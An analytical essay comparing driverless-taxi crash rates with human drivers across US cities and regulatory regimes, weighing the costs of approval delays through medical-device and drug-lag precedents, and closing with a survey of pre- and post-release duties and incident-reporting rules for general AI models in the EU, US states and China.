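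The reduction has been stable as the mileage has grown. Waymo's first peer-reviewed study of this kind covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*. They sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to Jang's (2026) summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. The newer figures have the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type where human drivers would have had 404. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

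The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, accounted for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. These percentages are based on only nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, as Jang notes in the earlier paper on insurance pricing. No similar figure exists for careful drivers, so the data show that Waymo is safer than ordinary traffic but cannot show directly that it meets the United Nations standard.

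Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths. At the average American rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, too few to distinguish a safer system from luck. The count of three serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of that count until it has the police report.

### The insurance institute's analysis

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked Waymo's record by a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, the insurers' research institute. They started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation off, or without a real crash, which left 736.

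They then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This avoids estimating how many crashes human drivers don't report. They counted every "maybe" as a yes and found 159 such crashes across all companies, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no driver. Waymo had driven about 50 million miles in that time, so its rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

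The judgements are subjective, but they can be partly checked against the federal data, which recorded police involvement in 68 per cent of the crashes that the researchers considered reportable and 16 per cent of those they did not. The researchers also judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes.

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The IIHS study partly meets that demand, but Waymo still supplied the mileage and crash descriptions. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covered only one company in four mostly warm cities, and it excluded freeways, where Waymo has since had trouble with closed lanes.

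### Companies that do not publish their mileage

Tesla's robotaxis have too little published mileage for a useful crash rate. In July 2026 the company cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident, according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. At the human injury rate that Waymo uses for Austin, human drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and would have none 29 per cent of the time. Even if "notable" covers every injury, the upper bound from the rule of three is 2.4 times the human rate.

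The early record of Tesla's Cybercab, a car built for driverless service, is also hard to interpret. It had eight crashes in its first two months, Loynds wrote in November in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). Only four happened in driverless taxi service, all at about 8 km/h or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. Whether eight crashes is a good or poor record depends on how far the cars drove.

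Teoh and colleagues found 53 crashes involving Zoox vehicles in their sample, 10 of them reportable, meaning serious enough that someone might call the police. Cruise had 141 crashes, 50 of them reportable. That is a larger share (35 per cent, against 19 per cent for Zoox and 18 per cent for Waymo), but without mileage figures nobody can say whether Cruise had more reportable crashes per mile. Chinese operators are even harder to assess, because neither their individual crash reports nor their mileage is public.

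*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates the missing American mileage from Waymo's total, which was about 170 million miles by December 2025. Waymo's share of the industry was 49 per cent by one measure and 68 per cent by another, so the industry total could be from 250 to 347 million miles. Using the average share, the paper estimated that incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Part of that fall may not be real, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025.

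### Flaws in the federal crash data

The federal reports have other problems that a simple count would miss. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang collected 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 and used a language model to sort them into the crash types that NHTSA uses for human drivers. Jang then compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data but cannot show who crashes more often.

Companies describe driverless operation differently. When a Waymo car has no driver, the company enters "None" as the operator type, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576. An industry-wide study that counted only "None" would therefore leave out almost every other company.

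Tow-aways are also a poor measure of how serious a robotaxi crash was. Among Jang's incidents, only the automated car was towed in 791 and only the other vehicle in 159. Automated cars are usually stationary when another vehicle hits them, so damage alone would not produce this difference. An operator may tow a car with a knocked sensor that a private owner would drive home. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, crashes while reversing look 10.3 times as common among automated cars as among human-driven ones. The excess disappears when only tows of the other vehicle count.

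Crashes cause fewer injuries when a car is empty. About half of the driverless cars in the crashes Jang studied had nobody inside. Someone was hurt in 14 per cent of crashes with an empty car and 44 per cent of those with an occupied one, compared with 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap in severity between crashes of automated and human-driven cars.

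Miles driven without passengers weaken the injury comparison, but they cannot fully explain Waymo's advantage. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also 82 per cent less common. Injury crashes involving pedestrians are down by 93 per cent, and a pedestrian's risk does not depend on whether the taxi has a passenger. An empty car also puts fewer people at risk on a given mile, which is a real benefit unless the empty miles are extra traffic.

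The crash descriptions are a weaker source than they look, because the companies write them. Data on where the vehicles touched identified 26 crashes in which the automated car hit the other vehicle. The language model's classifications, based on the companies' descriptions, matched in only seven of them. Jang therefore used the contact data to study who hit whom. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while human drivers hit and are hit equally often.

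### Five cities under different state rules

Waymo runs similar software in all five areas, so comparing its crash rates across them removes most of the differences between companies. California required permits throughout, but did not add its current requirements for test miles and a safety case until April 2026. Georgia's 2017 law, Senate Bill 219, requires registration and insurance but no safety permit.

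| Area | State rule for most of the period | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Permits | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | Permits | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| Phoenix | Written statements | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| Austin | No authorisation | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
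| Atlanta | No safety permit | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is largest in San Francisco and smallest in Los Angeles, though both cities are under the same state rules. If California's permits made Waymo safer there than elsewhere, both should have larger reductions than cities in other states. Austin and Atlanta, which have the fewest requirements, had the largest reductions in airbag crashes, but Austin had only five such crashes and Atlanta two.

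Combining the cities gives more crashes to analyze, but the answer then depends on the measure. The last row uses the crashes and human rates from Teoh and colleagues' study, which ended before Waymo had driverless service in Atlanta.

| Measure | California | Other states | California compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 32% higher |
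| Injury crashes as a share of the human benchmark, to June 2026 | 16% | 23% | 32% lower |
| Airbag crashes as a share of the human benchmark, to June 2026 | 19% | 18% | 3% higher |
| Police-reportable crashes as a share of the human benchmark, 2021–2024 | 52% | 25% | About twice as high |

The results in the second and fourth rows are both statistically significant by the usual test, which treats each crash as an independent event. One suggests that strict rules help, and the other suggests that they do harm.

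Most of the disagreement comes from San Francisco. Waymo compares its cars there with human drivers on the same dense streets. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not drive, and found a human crash rate only about half of Phoenix's. Waymo's reduction against that lower benchmark was 35 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in Phoenix. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer here because it matches the streets, but it also makes California's advantage depend entirely on San Francisco, since Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers is about 50 per cent higher in Los Angeles than in the three areas outside California.

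Reporting rules also distort the comparison. Arizona required a police report for property damage above $300, while California and Texas set the limit at $1,000. Arizona's records therefore captured a larger share of minor human crashes, which makes Waymo look better in Phoenix.

The airbag figures are the least affected by these problems, and they show almost no difference. Allowing only for chance, California's true rate could still be anywhere from a third lower to 60 per cent higher than the others'. The data from the five cities provide no good evidence that stricter permits reduced Waymo's crashes, but a useful effect remains possible.

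Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted by Waymo (2026), said that consistent results across locations help support the conclusions. This consistency makes it less likely that Waymo's advantage over human drivers comes from one unusual city. But it cannot show whether Waymo needs no regulatory supervision or applies the strictest state's lessons everywhere.

### What could hide or imitate an effect

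The most serious problem is shared software. In Teoh and colleagues' figures, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell by 37 per cent in Phoenix and 42 per cent in San Francisco between 2023 and 2024. The numbers are small, with 10 crashes in Phoenix and 6 in San Francisco in 2023, but one would expect similar falls under different rules if the same updates reached both cities.

Suppose a Californian test leads a company to improve its software, cutting crashes by 40 per cent in California. If four-fifths of that gain reaches other states, crashes there fall by 32 per cent. California's crash rate would then be only 12 per cent lower than the other states', and a study comparing them would miss most of the test's effect. If the whole gain reached the other states, the study would find no effect.

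Companies also choose where to start. Waymo began paid driverless service in Phoenix, which has the lowest injury rate for human driving of the five areas. None of the five has much snow. A lenient state can therefore have a good record because its easy roads attracted companies, or a poor one because it attracted companies that were not ready for a stricter state. Comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same area corrects for some of this, but a road that is easy for people may be hard for software.

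Approval can result from a good safety record as well as cause one. Under staged permission, companies that do well get to drive more and so make up more of the state's total miles, while companies that do badly may disappear from the data. Cruise had 32 of its 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes in San Francisco, and California suspended its permits in October 2023. Removing a dangerous operator is one of the main things a permit system can do, but a comparison restricted to Waymo leaves out that benefit of California's system.

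A change that coincides with a new rule can look like the rule's effect. California's police gained the power to issue notices to driverless cars on 1 July 2026. In the three months that followed, Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state, down from 291 in the previous quarter, even though it drove 18 per cent more miles (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). These figures imply that collisions, including the slightest contact, fell from about 10.3 to 6.0 per million miles.

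The count fell by more than 40 per cent after the police notices began. Over the same period, Waymo updated its software in June and kept its cars off freeways for part of both quarters, and the share of its Californian miles with no rider rose from 41 to 48 per cent. Without the same count from a state that did not change its rules, nobody can tell how much the notices and each of these other factors contributed. Changes in the number of empty cars could also distort comparisons of injuries between cities, since other states do not publish equivalent figures.

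### Medical devices approved in Europe or America first

Medical devices are a precedent with far more products, many of which European and American regulators approved on different dates. European regulators generally checked whether a device was safe and performed as intended, while American regulators usually also wanted clinical evidence that a high-risk device was effective.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) studied 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. They grouped the devices by where they were first approved and looked for later safety alerts and recalls. They published the study in the medical journal BMJ as *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States*.

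| First approval | Devices | With a safety alert or recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 232 | 62 | 27% |
| United States | 77 | 11 | 14% |

After adjusting for differences between the devices, the researchers found that those approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls (margin of error 1.4 to 6.2). This is better evidence for strict checks before approval than any available for robotaxis. It fits the idea that American review kept out some bad devices or made companies improve them.

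Manufacturers chose where to apply first, so the comparison of recalls does not prove that idea. A company with a risky device or weak evidence had good reason to start in Europe. The European group also includes 103 devices that had no American approval at all, some of which may never have been good enough to get it. Recall counts also don't measure how many patients were injured, and a widely used device has more chances to reveal a fault, just as a large robotaxi fleet has more crashes.

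The study could still find a difference because each device was a separate product with its own approval dates. Robotaxi researchers have only a handful of companies to study, and each changes its product many times a year. If several countries begin to approve automated driving systems under the new UN regulation, researchers could track each system by when and where it was first approved. Mutual recognition would make this harder because there would be fewer independent decisions to compare.

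### How large a study would have to be

Comparing strict and lenient cities at a single point in time would require an unrealistic number of cities. After allowing for chance, injury results relative to human drivers in the five areas typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6. If other cities vary as much, detecting a 20 per cent effect of the rules would take roughly 70 cities in each group, no matter how far the cars drove, but Waymo offered public rides in just over ten cities in July 2026.

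A difference-in-differences study avoids this problem by comparing each city with its own past. Texas is the obvious place to study because Waymo was already running there when the state introduced its authorisation requirement in May 2026. But Waymo's Austin cars had only 11 injury crashes up to the end of June, and no more data can be collected for that period. Even with unlimited data from later years and other states, a study based on Austin could reliably detect a fall in the injury crash rate only if it were about 57 per cent or more. Waymo opened its service in Dallas and Houston in February, too late to add much data.

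A study planned before the next rule change could do better. It would have four crash counts, n₁ to n₄: before and after the change, in states that changed their rules and states that did not. If r is the crash rate under the new rule divided by the rate without it, the smallest effect that the study would detect 80 per cent of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

|ln r| = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄)

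Suppose Waymo keeps driving 4 million miles a week, half of them in states that change their rules, and researchers collect data for two years before the change and two years after. They would then have 208 million miles from each period for the states that changed their rules, and the same for the states that didn't.

| Outcome | Crashes per million miles | Expected crashes in a group without the effect | Smallest detectable reduction |
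|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 2 | None, even if the rule prevented them all |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 60 | 56% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 139 | 40% |
| Any contact, at California's rate for July to September 2026 | 6.0 | 1,250 | 15% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that nothing else changes differently between the two sets of states. The most sensitive measure is also the least important, since a rule could prevent many minor collisions without preventing any deaths. In about 41 per cent of the collisions that Waymo reports to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

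Shared software would shrink the measured effect further. In the earlier example, a requirement that cut crashes by 40 per cent left a difference of only 12 per cent between the states, which would not be detectable in this study on any measure in the table. Driving more miles would help only if the states' crash rates still differed.

Comparing companies would deal with this better. A company that does not operate in the state with the new rule has no need to change its software, so it can serve as the comparison for companies that operate there. This requires mileage data from Tesla, Zoox and the other companies. Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its miles by month and location, and state whether a driver was supervising. This would take companies little effort, since they already know where their cars go.

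Researchers could also study a rule aimed at one fault, since its effect on that fault might be much larger than its effect on crashes in general. If a compulsory school-bus test halved illegal passes, a study would need about 80 passes in each of three groups and 40 in the fourth. Austin's school district alone had counted 24 by the middle of one school year, so bus cameras in several cities could record enough without researchers having to wait for children to be injured.

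## What waiting for approval costs

If automated vehicles are safer than the drivers they replace, delaying them for a year means more people are injured. The number of additional injuries depends on how far the vehicles would have driven, how much safer they are, and whether the lack of approval kept them off the road. Deployment figures are the best evidence on the last of these.

### Where driverless taxis run

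*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relays Waymo's September fleet sizes by city. Hubbard reports California's ride count from state data. The Chinese companies mostly publish company-wide totals. The totals below come from two stock-exchange filings, Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) and WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and from a summary of Baidu's results, *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026).

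| Place | Robotaxis | Cities | Published use | Paid driverless service began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Over 2,100 | Bay Area, Los Angeles, San Diego | 357,000 rides a week | June 2022 (Cruise), August 2023 (Waymo) |
| Arizona | Over 500 | Phoenix | None | October 2020 |
| Texas | Over 450 | Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | None | March 2025 |
| Florida | Over 250 | Miami, Orlando, Tampa | None | January 2026 |
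| Georgia | Over 200 | Atlanta | None | June 2025 |
| Tennessee | Over 100 | Nashville | None | 2026 |
| Colorado | Dozens | Denver | None | September 2026 |
| China | Pony.ai 2,768 (all countries), WeRide about 1,700, Baidu not stated | Beijing, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Wuhan and others | WeRide: 21 rides per car per day. Baidu: 1.6 million miles a week, all countries | August 2022, Wuhan |
| United Arab Emirates | About 600 (WeRide) | Abu Dhabi, Dubai | None | November 2025, Abu Dhabi |
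| Croatia | Not stated | Zagreb | About 4,200 miles a week | Not begun; driverless trial for invited riders since September 2026 |
| Spain | Testing | Madrid | None | Planned for the end of 2026 |
| Japan | No robotaxi service | Carts in Eiheiji | None | Level 4 carts since May 2023 |

The American rows count only Waymo's cars. The Chinese and Gulf totals may include cars that still carry staff.

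Herger estimates that Waymo gives about 4 million rides a month nationwide, based on a figure of 1.4 million for the Bay Area. The Bay Area figure is probably too high, because the state counted only 1.53 million rides in all of California in September. If Waymo's cars elsewhere each gave as many rides as those in California, the national total would be about 2.8 million.

### How much the rules explain

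Fleets are not consistently smaller where rules are stricter. California has the most demanding permits of the states described earlier and more than half of Waymo's cars, and Chinese cities also require permission before a service starts.

In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to run without a driver in San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas. In San Diego it needed approval from California's passenger-carrier regulator, which came in mid-August. Florida requires no such permit, yet *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that San Diego and Tampa opened together at the start of September, along with Denver. Unless Waymo held Tampa back to launch the cities together, this suggests that the permit delayed the San Diego opening by a few weeks at most.

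In the District of Columbia, where Waymo had planned to open in 2026, a ban accounts for the whole delay. Much of Europe is in a similar position because few countries there have traffic rules for driverless vehicles. Approval can come quickly where a government is willing. WeRide and Uber announced a Madrid service in June and obtained a Spanish licence in September (Monika, 2026, *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*). The licence covers testing, so the planned opening could still be delayed.

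The developers' location matters at least as much. Waymo, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide all built their main fleets in the country where they do most of their engineering, and most of their expansion abroad is recent. Europe has no robotaxi developer of comparable size. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told business leaders in November that China and the United States had gradually opened their roads and that more countries should follow, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). Both countries have opened their roads, but the leading companies also come from there, so the deployment totals cannot separate the effect of open roads from that of the developers' location.

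Money limits expansion too. Waymo has arranged $5 billion of debt to pay for growth, Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. WeRide spent 1.45 times its revenue on research and development in the third quarter. Its cash and similar assets fell by about 2.5 billion yuan in nine months, to 4.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). A company in that position cannot open everywhere at once, even where the law allows it. Chinese firms therefore often leave local partners to buy and run the cars abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Robotaxi companies compete for city permits, dense demand, carmakers' production capacity and outside capital, according to 虎嗅网's analysis of Pony.ai, *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026).

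Robotaxis should be more attractive in Europe because removing the driver saves more where wages are high. Pony.ai and Uber plan to put more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities and are targeting markets with high fares (杨, 2026, *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*). WeRide already earns over 90 per cent of its robotaxi revenue abroad, though only about a quarter of its robotaxis are in the Middle East. Some of that revenue may come from technology fees rather than fares. Europe's high wages therefore make its late start harder to explain.

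Demand may now be the tighter limit in California. Waymo's rides there fell 3 per cent in the third quarter while its mileage rose 18 per cent. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though driving to prepare for new areas could also explain the extra mileage.

The Gulf is the best evidence that governments still matter. It has no leading developer, yet Abu Dhabi had paid driverless rides before any European city, with local partners paying for the cars. Europe could probably have had a similar service by now if more countries had created a legal route. But that delay comes from having no approval procedure, so it is weak evidence of how much is lost when a procedure is demanding.

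### Permission without products: Level 3 cars

Level 3 cars are a useful test because regulators allowed them early. UN Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and Germany approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot that December. Mercedes began selling it in 2022, and BMW began selling its own system in 2024. In early 2026 both companies dropped the feature from the updated versions of their flagship saloons, after few customers had paid for it. Mercedes plans to offer a more capable version later.

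The rules cannot be the whole reason. Since January 2023 they have allowed speeds up to 130 km/h, but Mercedes's system reached only 95 km/h and BMW's stayed at 60. Buyers paid thousands of euros for a feature that worked mainly on motorways in good conditions, and still had to be ready to take over. Manufacturers also had to fit expensive extra sensors. Driver assistance is easier to sell because it works on far more roads, even though the driver must keep watching. WeRide alone has delivered more than 100,000 units of a system that carmakers use mostly for advanced driver assistance.

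The original limit of 60 km/h does not explain why carmakers left most of the later permission unused. A defender of faster approval could argue that the limit led carmakers to develop a traffic-jam product that few people wanted. That may have delayed them by a year or two.

### Kalra and Groves on releasing imperfect cars

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting comes from two RAND researchers, Kalra and Groves. Their *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) describes a model that compares road deaths in a future with automated vehicles and a future without them. Users supply the inputs, none of which the model predicts. They choose how fast traffic grows, how quickly people adopt the vehicles, how safe the vehicles are at first and how fast they improve. They can also assume that ordinary cars become safer, that automation makes people travel more, or that older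 automated cars receive updates.

If total traffic stays the same, the core of the calculation is

lives saved in a year = M × s × (r_h − r_a)

where M is the total distance driven, s is the automated share of it, and r_h and r_a are the death rates per mile for human drivers and automated vehicles. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, with about 36,000 deaths. If automated cars did 1 per cent of that driving and were 10 per cent safer, they would save about 36 lives a year. At 80 per cent of the driving and 90 per cent safer, they would save about 26,000.

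RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the model with two policies.

| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars do 80% of driving | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The researchers ran 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives than waiting in all of them over the long term, and in most of them over the near term.

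Very little of the early policy's advantage comes from the years when the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. In the RAND example, they become about 90 per cent safer by 2035. If adoption and safety both rose in a straight line, less than a tenth of the 1.1 million lives would be saved before then. Most of the advantage comes from starting adoption 20 years sooner, which puts far more people in very safe cars in the 2040s and 2050s. A review lasting a few months would lead to far fewer deaths than this comparison might suggest, unless it also slowed adoption for years.

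Early release also does better partly because cars in the model improve through use. Waymo came close to improving quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves had thought implausible. After 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of American traffic, it had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo had also learned from simulation and from years of driving with safety staff. A small, restricted fleet may therefore provide much of the learning that, in the model, comes from mass use, which supports staged permission.

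Kalra thought the right threshold for releasing cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect, because of the risk of a backlash. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the work.

### An estimate of one year's delay

California has enough data for a rough calculation. Suppose a new approval rule had kept a service the size of Waymo's off the state's roads for a year. The inputs are:

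- D = 133.2 million miles driven in a year, which is four times the total for July to September 2026.
- R = 69.4 million miles of human driving replaced. This counts only the 52.1 per cent of Waymo's miles with a rider on board.
- r = 0.214 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles of human driving, from Waymo's benchmark for its five areas.
- k = the system's crash rate divided by the human rate. Waymo's 95 per cent reduction gives 0.05.

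The number of serious crashes that a year of service prevents is

r × (R − kD)

| Assumption | Serious crashes prevented |
|---|---|
| Waymo's measured reduction of 95% | 13 |
| The same, but every mile replaces a human-driven mile | 27 |
| Reduction of 82%, as for injury crashes generally | 10 |
| System only 10% safer than human drivers | −11 |
| System twice as dangerous as human drivers | −42 |

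A negative number means that the service causes extra crashes, so the delay prevents them. In the fourth row, the system is safer per mile than human drivers but still causes extra crashes, because it drives nearly twice as far as the people it replaces would have driven. On these inputs, a robotaxi must be about 48 per cent safer per mile than a human driver to avoid adding crashes. The true threshold is lower where robotaxis replace ordinary taxis, which also drive around empty, and higher where riders would otherwise have taken a train. The calculation also ignores the fact that empty cars have nobody inside to injure.

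Officials would not have known which row applied. Waymo's 95 per cent comes from driving on public roads and is based on only three serious crashes. If officials had thought there was a one-in-four chance that the system was twice as dangerous as human drivers, and otherwise that it was as good as Waymo's, the expected benefit of a year's service would have been about zero. Evidence from other countries would not have helped much. Li says that robotaxis' safety record is about ten times as good as human drivers', but Baidu does not publish the crash data needed to check that. Pony.ai reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40 per cent as much as insuring a taxi with a driver. That suggests insurers expect fewer or cheaper claims, but premiums also depend on competition and the terms of the policy.

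Delay does more harm when a service is growing. Waymo's mileage in California nearly doubled in the past year. If it kept doubling and the 95 per cent reduction held, the service would prevent about 415 serious crashes over five years. If the service started a year late, it would prevent about 201 over the same period, because its fleet would be smaller each year than it would have been without the delay.

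A halt after a terrible crash could do more harm than the review. If the service started on time but was halted for three years after its first year, and growth then resumed where it had stopped, it would prevent only about 40 crashes in the five years. A one-year review that removed this risk entirely would save more people than an immediate start only if the chance of such a halt were above 57 per cent. That seems too high for the whole industry, since Waymo kept running in the same city when California suspended Cruise. The chance may be much higher for a single careless company, and Cruise's driverless service never came back.

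### The drug lag

Economists and doctors had much the same argument about medicines in the 1970s. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mainly in Europe, the US Congress required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had since fallen by more than half. He concluded that patients lost more from missing or late drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

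A fall within one country could have other causes, such as a shortage of new scientific ideas, so a comparison between countries was more persuasive. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the dates on which new drugs reached Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many arrived first in Britain. Nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. People called the difference the "drug lag".

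The main objection is that counting drugs does not measure health. Many new drugs add little to existing ones, and some do harm that takes years to appear. Britain began using practolol, a heart drug, in 1970. It damaged some patients' eyes and caused dangerous scarring in the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. American regulators never approved it. In a comparison of approval dates up to 1971, practolol looks like a benefit that Americans missed.

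Wardell and Peltzman were still right that the victims of delay are hard to see. Patients injured by practolol could name the drug, but nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious. The same is true of robotaxis, because someone injured by a human driver during a review does not know that a robotaxi might have been there instead. Comparing launch dates does not correct this bias on its own. Cruise charged for driverless rides in San Francisco 14 months before Waymo did, and a table of launch dates would count those months in California's favour.

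## Whether the evidence applies to general AI systems

The vehicle record's lessons about companies and regulators apply to general AI much better than its crash rates do. AI developers have also found faults late, and regulators have learned of them from people other than the developers. But robotaxis usually fail one at a time, on known roads, where somebody can see them. The worst failures people fear from general AI might have none of those features.

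### Duties before and after release

In the EU and the United States, a company can release a general AI model without an authority's approval. The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Makers of the most capable models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine the company. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new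 transparency requirements*.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it and Meta has not. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), but they don't have to wait for a reply. The AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

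California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar design. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable), a developer must publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). New York's RAISE Act, which METR (2026) describes as otherwise quite similar, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a third law, which adds audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

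All these places require companies to report serious incidents. In the table, the EU deadlines come from the Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, California's from the statute as published by Counsel Stack, and New York's from the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The last row repeats the American vehicle rule for comparison.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
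|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
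| US federal crash order | The company has notice of a crash, even from an unverified news story | 5 days for the more serious crashes |

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does little to make developers discover incidents sooner. In California, a developer that takes two months to notice an incident still has 15 days from then to report it.

China comes closest to requiring approval before use. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must in practice complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000. The questions mainly concern content, such as political statements and discrimination, and provide little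 evidence of what an agent might do on other people's computers. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 1,000 questions would still be consistent with a rate of three bad answers per thousand.

### A study of 480 incidents

Reporting duties help only if somebody notices an incident and the company then acts. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for evidence of this in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They began with 1,365 records and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, misinformation and deliberate misuse. They then searched the reports and database fields for keywords showing whether companies had followed nine provisions drawn from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary American framework.

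| What the public reports contained | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring after release that the AI Act describes | 77.1% |
| No evidence of a formal incident report, where the incident was serious enough to need one | 82.9% |
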